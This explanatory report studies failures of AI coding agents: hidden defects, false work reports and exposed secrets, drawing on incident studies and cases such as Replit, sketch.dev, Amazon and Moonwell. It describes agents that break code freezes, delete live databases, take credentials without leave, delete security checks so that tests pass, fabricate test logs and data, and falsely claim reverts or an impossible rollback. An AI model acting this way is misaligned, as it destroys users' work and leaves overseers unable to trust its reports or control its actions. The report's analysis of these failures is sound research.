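# Hidden Errors and Exposed Information in AI-Assisted Professional Work, and What Caught Them

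## What AI assistants do at work and how their failures come to light

AI assistants are systems that write or edit code or text for people at work. Editing software has offered to complete programmers' half-typed lines for about 30 years, according to *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 review by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for security and justice. Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text and code, then brought assistants that hold a conversation and write whole programs. Since early 2025, there has also been a spread of agents, which are assistants that can act by themselves, for example by running commands, editing files or posting online. eu-LISA cites a survey by Cortex in which 85% of software engineers used AI assistants to write new code and 73% to rework existing code. The code-hosting company GitHub reports that agents already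 rank among the top contributors in many organisations by number of proposed changes.

AI assistants have left errors in work that looked finished, reported fixes they hadn't made, and exposed passwords and private data. The known cases are only those that someone noticed, so they are not a representative sample of all such failures. How much they differ from the rest depends on who checks an assistant's work and when.

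### A bug fix from request to merge

A software project keeps its files and their change history in a repository, which may be private to a company or open to the public. Many projects also keep tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an online shop that subtracts the same discount twice.

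The language model in an agent can only produce text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for its coding agent, the surrounding software supplies tools for reading files, searching, editing and running commands. The model requests a tool, the software runs it, and the model uses the output to make its next request. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests would typically run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent can run any command the developer could run in the same terminal, so a small request can have large effects.

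The loop ends when the model judges the task complete. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the agent then "hands back something it believes works". The agent also provides a work report, its own account of what it did, checked and achieved. Separately, the software keeps a work record, the log of commands, outputs and file changes. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the developer's machine. The model that did the work also writes the report, and nothing in the loop as Anthropic describes it ensures that the report matches the record. When a long session exceeds the model's input limit, the software condenses the conversation into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost.

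Teams normally submit the fix as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch (a separate line of the project's history) into another. GitHub runs a fairly complete set of checks on the work of its own agent, Copilot cloud agent. The agent works on its own branch in a temporary environment, where it can run tests. Before it completes the pull request, GitHub uses CodeQL to look for security weaknesses in the new code, compares newly added libraries with a database of known dangers, and scans for secrets (passwords, access tokens and keys that let whoever holds them into a system). An AI reviewer also reviews the code, and the agent tries to fix whatever these checks find. Since June 2026, the scans have also covered code from other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party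 coding agents* (2026).

According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent then updates the pull request's description with the changes it made, and colleagues see this description as the report of its work. By default, the project's own automated workflows, which can include the team's full test suite, don't run until a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes separate tabs where the reviewer can find the description, the test results, the scan findings and the changed lines. A person must merge the pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it.

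Other settings have fewer checks. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* notes that only some repositories require an approving review and passing tests. A team can also set a pull request to merge automatically once its requirements are met, which GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* recommends for speed. On a developer's own machine, an agent's edits take effect before any pull request exists. In recent versions of Claude Code, an automatic classifier reviews most actions in place of the developer by default. Claude Code can undo file edits from snapshots, but Anthropic states that it cannot undo actions on remote databases or live deployments. An assistant that drafts a letter or a legal brief is subject to almost none of these safeguards, and its text goes to a person who may or may not read it closely.

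The tests would catch a botched repair of the discount if somebody had written a test that uses a discount code. A security scanner searches for dangerous patterns, and a wrong price isn't one. The human reviewer sees the changed lines and the description, but has to open the session log to find out whether the agent ran the tests listed in the description. GitHub links to that log in each of the agent's commit messages (the notes attached to saved changes), but none of the checks GitHub lists compares the description with the log. The input to GitHub's AI reviewer can include the pull request's title and body, so a wrong description may reach that reviewer too.

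Any automated safeguard, whether a test suite, a scanner, a blocking rule or an AI reviewer, can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm about sound work. GitHub warns of both for its AI reviewer and tells customers to supplement it with careful human review.

### Hidden defects, false reports and disclosures

A hidden defect is an error in delivered work that neither an ordinary look nor the existing tests reveal. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) retells the case of a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent never checked the size of the data or the price tiers. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated services that already existed, and gave no warning. Everything ran, and no test or scanner caught the problem. The developer found out six months later, from a bill of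 $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30.

A false report is a work report with at least one claim that the work record contradicts or does not support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user whose program gave errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user discovered that this was false by restarting the server and getting the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the code discarded every database instruction because each chunk of instructions began with a comment.

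Disclosure occurs when confidential material reaches a person, service or public place not entitled to it. In an incident that Al Hasan and Biswas examined, a user asked an agent to debug a service returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, took secrets from a settings file and put them in a web request, and they ended up in an outside service's logs.

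People sometimes write that an assistant "planted" an error. The word means that delivered work contains an error a casual reader won't see, whether or not anything intended it to be there. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise apply the labels "deception" and "fabrication" to patterns in the output, and explicitly not to the model's intent. A confession doesn't establish intent either. One agent in their set broke a data-collection program, invented a history of code changes to explain the crash, and later wrote "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it". The same model generated both the confession and the invented history, and the confession is no better as evidence of a motive.

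### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence begins with a user's public complaint, as when Replit's AI agent deleted a live database during a code freeze. These accounts appear quickly and are often detailed. But users tend to report damage that is visible and serious enough to anger them, and they may leave out the instruction that prompted the agent's action.

A company's post-mortem can draw on internal logs that outsiders don't have, but the company decides what to release and has an interest in keeping its customers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had admitted to performance problems with Claude after users complained. Some customers felt the company had been gaslighting them, and people continued to speculate that the real cause was a shortage of computing power, which outsiders could not easily confirm or rule out.

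AI laboratories also disclose failures of their own models, often from tests they ran before release. These tests leave a complete record and may reveal behaviour that no customer has encountered yet. However, the laboratory designed the test and chose which results to publish, and a staged task may not resemble ordinary work. Court records are harder to dispute because they establish names, dates and documents, and an opposing party has every reason to look for errors. They are also a biased sample, because nobody may be looking for the same errors in an internal memo.

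Session logs come closest to showing ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 repositories. The logs came from developers who had left them in public repositories or had opted in to a logging service, so closed corporate work is largely absent. The study counted a failure only when the developer objected to it in the conversation, so it missed faults that developers fixed without comment or never noticed.

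Issue trackers, the public lists where users report software problems, contain thousands of complaints and provide the widest view of incidents so far.

### The 547 incidents of Al Hasan and Biswas

Al Hasan and Biswas, of Case Western Reserve University, collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI coding systems. A vote among three open-weight language models on each issue cut the pool to 789 candidates. The lead author and two annotators then read the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs that caused no operational harm. That left 547 confirmed failures, all of which arose in normal use rather than from attacks.

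To classify the issues, the first author built a list of categories from earlier research and from 118 of the issues. The two annotators trained together on 100 issues using that list, then independently coded sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author, measured by Cohen's kappa (which discounts chance agreement and reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly), was 0.93 and 1.00. These very high values show that the raters read the complaints alike, but they come from 69 issues, after joint training, and measure agreement with the person who wrote the categories. They don't measure whether the complaints were accurate, and the raters rarely had an execution log to check them against.

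The final scheme has 33 risk types, and one issue can carry several of them. These are the most frequent, with secret exposure included:

| Risk type | What it covers | Issues | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Ignoring an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operation | Irreversibly deleting data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Authorisation bypass | Getting round access limits | 100 | 18.3% |
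| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the project's state or of earlier rules | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Claiming an action or inquiry with no evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forging evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work with great authority | 50 | 9.1% |
| Secrets leakage | Exposing credentials or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
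| Insecure practices | Code that works but has security weaknesses | 41 | 7.5% |

Deception, fabrication and false assurance together account for 189 labels. The study counts these as 189 incidents, but one incident can have several labels, so there may be fewer separate incidents. The secrets leakage category includes passwords and keys, training data that a model reproduces, and material that crosses from one session into another. Of the 185 research papers selected for the study from 68,816 published between 2020 and 2025, none dealt with deception, fabrication or false assurance by coding agents, while ten dealt with copyright violation, which appeared in only one issue.

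The authors graded severity from 1 to 5 and rated 326 of the 547 incidents high (level 4, 176 incidents) or critical (level 5, 150 incidents). Critical means immediate and irreversible harm, and the cloud bill is one of their examples. Silent degradation, such as switching off security logic so that a failing test passes, is level 3. Of the 547 incidents, 411 led to system degradation, 170 to data loss, 101 to security breaches and 48 to financial loss.

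Over 65% of the incidents arose in bug fixing and in setup or configuration. The corpus contains only failures, so the authors say in the limitations section that they cannot estimate how often any kind of task fails. Bug fixing may appear often simply because developers ask agents to do it more than anything else. Some sentences elsewhere in the paper still suggest that these tasks are more dangerous, and describe risk that "scales directly" with an agent's freedom to act.

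Relying on trackers has other limits. They favour severe and observable failures, and companies that resolve an incident internally don't post it. Tools with busy trackers, especially Claude Code, dominate the set. Most of the incidents date from 2025, so the figures describe agents that vendors have since replaced, and the reports do not consistently name the model version. Al Hasan and Biswas also did not code how long each failure went unnoticed. The cloud-billing defect that went unnoticed for six months is a single case, and it was discovered because it eventually led to an invoice.

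### From a count to a rate

Write N for the number of tasks that people gave to agents, p for the share of tasks that went wrong, and d for the chance that somebody noticed a failure, posted it where the researchers looked, and got it past their filter. The expected count of cases is N × p × d, and therefore

p = count / (N × d).

Al Hasan and Biswas had 547 cases but knew neither the total number of tasks nor the chance that a failure is detected. Any values for those two are guesses, and the estimated failure rate depends on them. If there were a million tasks and one failure in ten was detected, the failure rate would be about 0.55%. If only one in a hundred was detected, it would be 5.5%. With that same detection rate and a hundred million tasks, it would be 0.055%.

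The ranking of risks is no more reliable, because d differs from one failure to another. A developer whose files vanish notices that afternoon, while a leaked key has no visible effect until someone uses it. If one in 20 destructive deletions reached the tracker and one in 200 leaks did, the 134 deletions would represent 2,680 real ones and the 44 leaks 8,800, so leaks would outrank deletions. This is probably why insecure code, a typical hidden defect, ranks so low in the table.

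Trends have the same problem. The count of category labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August. The increase may have happened because agents got worse, more people used them, or more users learned where to complain.

Random sampling avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues drew sessions at random from a collection of developer logs and checked 435 work reports against the records of the work, whether or not the user had complained. The total number of reports is therefore known, and detection depends on the two authors who checked them rather than on whether the user happened to notice an error. Still, the sessions came from developers who had agreed to public logging, and the researchers excluded 16 other reports because they could not decide whether those belonged in the study.

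## Defects in code that looked finished

Post-mortems, code histories and scans of large numbers of changes reveal hidden defects that seldom reach an issue tracker.

A reviewer mostly sees a diff, which shows removed lines in red and added lines in green. A defect gets past the reviewer when the program still runs, the existing tests still pass, and every changed line looks like code a competent programmer might write.

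### How a defect hides in a plausible change

Suppose the online shop with the doubled discount also sells abroad and gets the day's exchange rate from an outside service at checkout. If the service is down, the code stops with an error and the customer can't pay. An agent told to stop the crashes might wrap the request in a block that catches the error and does nothing with it, which programmers call swallowing an error. The reviewer sees added error handling, which good programmers are supposed to write, and may not notice that nothing now reports the failure or halts the sale.

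The program still needs an exchange rate, so the agent may invent one. In Python this takes one line, `rate = response.get("rate", 1.0)`, which uses 1.0 whenever the reply contains no rate. A customer paying in yen for a $50 shirt would then pay 50 yen. No error would appear in any log, and the default looks sensible to someone reading the code.

Deletions are harder to judge because the reviewer has to know what the old line was for. Suppose a test of an online shop fails because it logs in as one user and requests another user's order, which the shop's code blocks. The agent could fix the login in the test or delete the check that blocks the request. If it deletes the check, the test passes and the diff shows one deleted line among other cleanup, but anyone who guesses an order number can read the order.

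Agents also write protections and never connect them. DryRun Security, which sells automated code review, had three agents build two applications. *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, from Help Net Security, reports that every codebase contained code for rate limiting, which slows password guessing by capping how often a client can make requests, but none of the applications used it. The agents also wrote a correct login check for a game's ordinary web requests, but left it off the game's WebSocket, a connection that stays open during play. The reviewer of such a change sees a complete and correct function in a new file. The defect is a line missing from another file, which the diff does not show.

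Tests can hide defects too. Suppose the agent fails to repair the discount, and the shop still takes 10% off a $100 order twice. The agent runs the code, gets $81, and writes a test that expects $81. The correct price is $90, so this test will pass for as long as the bug remains and fail as soon as somebody fixes it. The reviewer sees new code with a passing test, and has to do the sum to object. (Agents sometimes claim passing tests that they never ran, but here the test really does pass.)

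A test may also replace a real component with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. A mock exchange-rate service fails only if the test's author makes it fail, so the swallowed error can go unnoticed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites a study in which 23% of agents' commits (saved changes) modified test files, compared with 13% of human commits, and 36% added or changed mocks, compared with 26%. The mock figures presumably refer to a smaller set of commits, since they are higher than the test-file figures. These counts don't show whether agents' code is better tested than people's or only looks that way.

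Defects can also come from the existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines whether agents that search a project for examples copy its weaknesses into new code. A copied weakness will look right to a reviewer who checks that new code matches the style of the old.

### The sketch.dev outage

One altered word caused an outage in 2025 at sketch.dev, which makes a coding agent. A language model was refactoring the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. As Schneier (2025) recounts in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, the model moved a block from one file to another and changed a `break` to a `continue` on the way. In most programming languages, `break` leaves a loop and `continue` skips to its next round. The following loop is a simplified illustration rather than sketch.dev's own code. It downloads a list page by page, and the diff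 shows it moving between files:

```diff
  old_file
- while number <= last:
-     page, error = fetch(number)
-     if error:
-         log(error)
-         break
-     save(page)
-     number = number + 1

  new_file
+ while number <= last:
+     page, error = fetch(number)
+     if error:
+         log(error)
+         continue
+     save(page)
+     number = number + 1
```

When every download succeeds, the two versions do the same thing, so a test with only successful downloads passes on both. When a download fails, both log the error, but the old version then leaves the loop, while the new one requests the same page again because it never reaches the line that increases the page number. If the fault persists, the new version repeats the request forever. At sketch.dev, the swap turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop and crashed the system.

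Davi Ottenheimer quotes the engineers' post-mortem in *Let AI Dangle*, on the blog flyingpenguin. The engineers wrote that they missed the edit during review because it was small and part of a larger movement of code. Git, the program that records the changes in most software projects, can recognise a whole file that has moved and changed slightly, but the engineers say it doesn't do the same for a block within a file. The reviewer therefore sees the deleted block in red in one place and the added block in green in another, and has to compare them line by line. The illustration has only seven lines to compare, but a big refactoring can have hundreds, nearly all of them identical.

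The post-mortem traces the error to the way agents move code. A person cuts and pastes the text, so any later difference is a deliberate edit. An agent writes one patch to delete the text and another to insert it, and can make transcription errors because it has to reproduce the text itself. The post-mortem's author had seen this kind of mistake long before language models, but thinks agents make it worse.

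sketch.dev responded by giving its agent a clipboard, so that it can copy text byte for byte. Ottenheimer calls this a short-sighted technical fix. People reviewed, merged and deployed the code, he argues, and a named person should vouch for every AI-generated change. He is right that somebody has to be responsible. But the reviewers at sketch.dev did look at this change, and the display buried the one word that mattered. Attaching a name to the approval wouldn't have made that word easier to see. The clipboard does remove this particular error, at least when the agent uses it.

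Schneier calls the outage a failure of processing integrity and considers the larger problem much harder to solve than this instance. A reader of his post suggested running automated tests on both the old and the new code. That would have worked if one of the tests had triggered the error, but another reader pointed out that programmers often don't write tests for error handling.

### Amazon's outages in two accounts

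Amazon and the press disagree about what part AI tools played in several of the company's outages. Unlike with open-source code, outsiders can't read the change that caused the trouble in either of the two disputes below.

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, had an outage in a tool that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* that the outage lasted 13 hours. The four said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also described an earlier incident involving Kiro, but Gizmodo reported that this one affected no customer-facing service.

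In February 2026, Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

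The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. The permissions explain how someone or something could delete a live environment, and Kiro's plan would explain why it happened. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so at least some earlier changes to live systems seem to have gone ahead without a second person's approval. The reported failure was a destructive action, though, not a hidden error in written code.

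In early March 2026, Amazon's shop and app had outages of almost six hours in which customers couldn't make purchases or see prices. The official cause was a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about recent incidents. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that the note described incidents with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault did wide damage, and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Fortune (2026) adds that the note traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, and that the reference to AI was gone from the document by the time of the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions.

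Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims, and it denies heise online's report that it introduced new approval rules for AI-assisted work.

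In the same statement, Amazon insists that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's error spread too far. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer acting on a wrong answer from an AI tool. That wrong answer is the best-established fact in the affair, since Amazon admits it against its own interest. The evidence that AI-written code took the shop down is much weaker. The deleted phrase shows that, before the meeting, somebody at Amazon considered AI-assisted changes a factor. Amazon may have cut it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

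### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Outsiders could read the code of Moonwell, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on several blockchains. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as collateral, and if its value falls too far, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. A component called an oracle supplies the prices.

One accepted form of collateral is cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH). Its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

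dollars per cbETH = (ETH per cbETH) × (dollars per ETH)

The dollar price of the token cbETH is its exchange rate with ETH multiplied by the dollar price of ETH, which at the time came to 1.12 × roughly $1,960, or about $2,200. On 15 February 2026, Moonwell switched on an oracle configuration that left out the price of ETH and reported cbETH at $1.12. Automated traders could then repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous account, they began within the same block of transactions and took 1,096 cbETH in all. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that no collateral covered. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that 181 users were affected.

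Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, spotted the wrong price after four minutes and almost completely stopped new borrowing of cbETH. Correcting the price required a five-day vote and waiting period, so seizures of existing collateral continued.

The error had already passed several reviews. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the pull request, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders favoured the upgrade. One test asserted that the price was greater than zero, a condition that $1.12 satisfied. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy observed that no test checked whether the price was sane, and that such a test would catch the error regardless of who wrote the code.

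Moonwell's own post-mortem, which Protos quotes in *DeFi, meet Claude*, confirms that the oracle used only the raw exchange rate. The attribution to AI comes from one line in the code's history, which lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author of a commit. That is good evidence that the model worked on the pull request, but it doesn't establish that the model chose the price formula. Rekt asserts that "The AI made the error", yet none of the contributions it credits to Claude sets the formula. Those contributions are a repaired number check, some error handling, the removal of an unused import, and the test for a positive price.

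*Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* (Web3 Is Going Just Great) reports that the auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. Mispriced assets had also left Moonwell with $1.7 million of bad debt in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November, losses that Protos traces to disruptions in other markets rather than to AI. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), has a much less cautious title and a summary labeled "AI generated".

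### Two smaller failures

A less damaging bug in Intel's librealsense project can be attributed to AI more firmly, because the faulty line and the AI authorship appear in the same commit. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identify a commit in which GitHub Copilot replaced a literal number of seconds with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`. The edit looked like an improvement, since a named constant explains what a number is for, but Copilot never defined the constant. The script, which measures camera frame rates, loaded normally and then failed at that line, because Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it. More than three weeks passed before a maintainer added the definition.

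By his own account, Alexey Grigorev lost a live website while using Claude Code to update a site. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the agent began destroying the network, the services and a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev noticed during the deletion and recovered the data with help from AWS support. He wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end.

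### How often AI-written commits contain defects

The largest independent measurement comes from Liu and colleagues. They searched public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) for commits whose metadata names an AI tool, and found 302,600 commits from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin across 6,299 repositories. They ran static analysis, which inspects code without running it, on the affected files before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the commit only if it was absent before and was on a line the commit had changed.

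They found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The other 52,000 or so were correctness and security problems. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem of any kind, and those commits averaged more than ten problems each.

The researchers then checked the newest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the problems they tracked were still there. Some of the others will have disappeared because somebody rewrote the code for other reasons, so the share that was deliberately fixed is lower than 77.3%.

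Static analysis can detect an undefined constant, but it cannot detect that a dollar price needs a second factor or that a `continue` used to be a `break`. The commit percentages therefore leave out many of the defects that are hardest to see and include many that matter little.

Earlier studies found very different rates because they measured different things. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites Pearce and colleagues, who found that roughly 40% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable in security-relevant scenarios. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed, with no improvement in newer or larger models. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public repositories. Python had the highest vulnerability rate there, with 12.1% of files containing at least one detectable weakness. Every task chosen for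 its security relevance gives the model a chance to introduce a vulnerability, whereas many files in an ordinary project do nothing an attacker could exploit.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

*Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's SSLab research group, counts publicly recorded vulnerabilities. It starts from security advisories, many of which carry a CVE number, an identifier in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to AppSec Labs, the tool traces each vulnerability through the project's history to the commit that introduced the code, then looks for more than 15 signatures of AI tools, such as bot email addresses and co-author lines.

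Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tool linked 78 CVEs to AI-generated code, 43 of which were of high or critical severity. The group warns that the results may contain errors. *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, in Infosecurity Magazine, gives monthly figures of six in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. As with the 2025 issue counts, wider use of AI coding tools could explain the rise.

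The tool scanned 46,831 advisories and traced 78 to AI. That 0.17% is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities AI causes, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix and the tracing depends on signatures that developers can remove. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher in the group, said the count (74 when he spoke) is a lower bound and not a ratio. His example was OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written. The group could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 800. AI wrote an unusually large share of the code in those projects, so his estimate may not hold for the rest.

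### Three studies by companies that sell checking tools

Companies that sell protection against bad code have published some of the most widely repeated figures. DryRun tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game, from realistic specifications with no security guidance. DryRun's own review product scanned every pull request and found at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30, or 87%. It reported 143 security issues.

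DryRun also scanned the complete code before and after the agents' work, and found these numbers of issues:

| Application | Before | After Claude | After Gemini | After Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The net rise over the six finished codebases is only 26. Either the agents repaired many problems along the way, or the 143 includes some problems more than once. DryRun had no human team build the same applications, so the 87% can't show that agents do worse than people.

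A report by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, counted 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request against 6.45 per human one, a ratio of about 1.7. Nolan describes the sample as 470 open-source pull requests, while CodeRabbit's sponsored article on Stack Overflow, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, says it was 470 repositories. The article reports that readability problems were three times as common in AI-assisted work. Logic and correctness errors were 75% more common, at 194 per hundred pull requests, or fewer than two of the nearly eleven issues in an average AI-assisted pull request. The human pull requests had more typos and more code that was difficult to test.

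Longer pull requests also have higher counts, and CodeRabbit itself notes that agents make very large changes easy, so part of the 1.7 figure could come from size alone.

ChannelNews reports that Curtail, which sells tools for testing and verifying code, ran more than 2,000 trials with 88 models from 24 laboratories and found that an agent fixing a bug also changed about four things it hadn't been asked to touch. The repaired code still passed its functional tests, which is evidence that passing a test suite does little to rule out side effects. Some of the unrequested changes may be harmless or even helpful, though, so they can't all be counted as defects.

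### Comparing AI-assisted code with human code

The evidence on whether AI makes code worse is mixed. In DryRun's experiment, Codex finished the allergy tracker with one issue fewer than the code had at the start. This is only one application, but it shows that an agent can add features without increasing the number of detected weaknesses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* notes that two research groups reached partly conflicting conclusions about security in user studies of programmers who worked with an assistant.

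An agent's defect rate may reflect its tasks as much as the quality of its code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that agents working in a developer's editor, such as Claude Code, are mostly seen doing maintenance, while cloud agents that submit pull requests, such as Codex, are seen writing new features. Projects also differ, so *Not All Agents Are Equal* compares agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repositories.

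Every such comparison also needs a group of commits that people wrote without AI, which is hard to find. Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching for its bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. GitHub Copilot left configuration files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Much AI-written code therefore ends up in the human group.

Let a be the defect rate of AI-assisted code, h the rate of purely human code, and c the share of the supposedly human group that is really AI-assisted. If the unlabelled AI code is like the labelled kind, the human group shows a rate of (1 − c)h + ca, and the gap that a study observes is

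a − [(1 − c)h + ca] = (1 − c)(a − h).

If c is 30%, a study would measure only 70% of the true difference. This would shrink a finding in favour of AI just as much as CodeRabbit's finding against it.

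## False accounts by an assistant of its own work

Developers use an assistant's report on its work to decide what to check and what to do next. If the report is false, they may skip the check that would have exposed a defect, or react to a problem that doesn't exist. In July 2025, an agent's false report led a user of Replit, a service that builds and runs software from plain-language requests, to believe he had lost data that he could still recover.

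### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted about his experience as he built an application on Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts by date. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype that had taken a few hours, and he praised Replit for doing part of its own quality testing. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he wrote that he wasn't even angry about it.

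His mood changed on 18 July, when he wrote that Replit "was lying and being deceptive all day". He complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and had lied about a unit test (a test of one small piece of a program).

The project was also under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything. But it ran commands without permission and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. Lemkin noticed the loss himself when he came back for another session. His post about it, reproduced in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, is dated 18 July.

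The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. About a day later, on 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback undoes.

Lemkin went back to work, but on 20 July he complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted the complaint.

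Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not make its reports more accurate. Lemkin kept using the service after what he called "mega improvements", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

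Accounts of the case disagree about when the agent invented the data. SFist describes the invented records as an attempt to cover up the deletion, and so does OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*. Lemkin's posts support the opposite order. The Register places his complaint about fake data and the unit test before the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company database* has him complaining of made-up data by Day 8 of his experiment and discovering the deletion on Day 9. (The day numbers don't quite fit the calendar. If 17 July was Day 7, as Lemkin wrote, Day 9 was 19 July, a day after his post about the deletion. The order of events is the same either way.)

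According to Lemkin's own posts, which are the best source, the agent was already inventing data before it deleted anything, so it can't have invented that data to hide the deletion. Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted live data but doesn't mention invented records, so it doesn't show which came first. The OECD entry is weak evidence because an AI system generated its text, and it describes the data loss as permanent even though Lemkin recovered the data.

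In a video, Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. The Register does not date the database, so the agent may have created it after the deletion.

### Issue #8549

One of the 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected dates from 30 September 2025. A developer was using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's machines. The developer told the agent to add new code without changing existing code. The agent modified `wrangler.toml`, the project's configuration file, and the system failed to start.

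When the developer pointed out the forbidden change, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that `git diff` showed no changes, but the modifications were still there. In the same job, the agent added a library without checking that it would run on Cloudflare, which crashed the live service and forced an emergency rollback. The developer lost several hours.

In the complaint as Al Hasan and Biswas quote it, the developer doesn't say which check exposed the false report. The failed start indicated a problem with the configuration. To know that the change remained after the supposed revert, the developer must have opened the file or run the comparison independently. Either check takes a few seconds, but the developer first needs a reason to doubt the agent.

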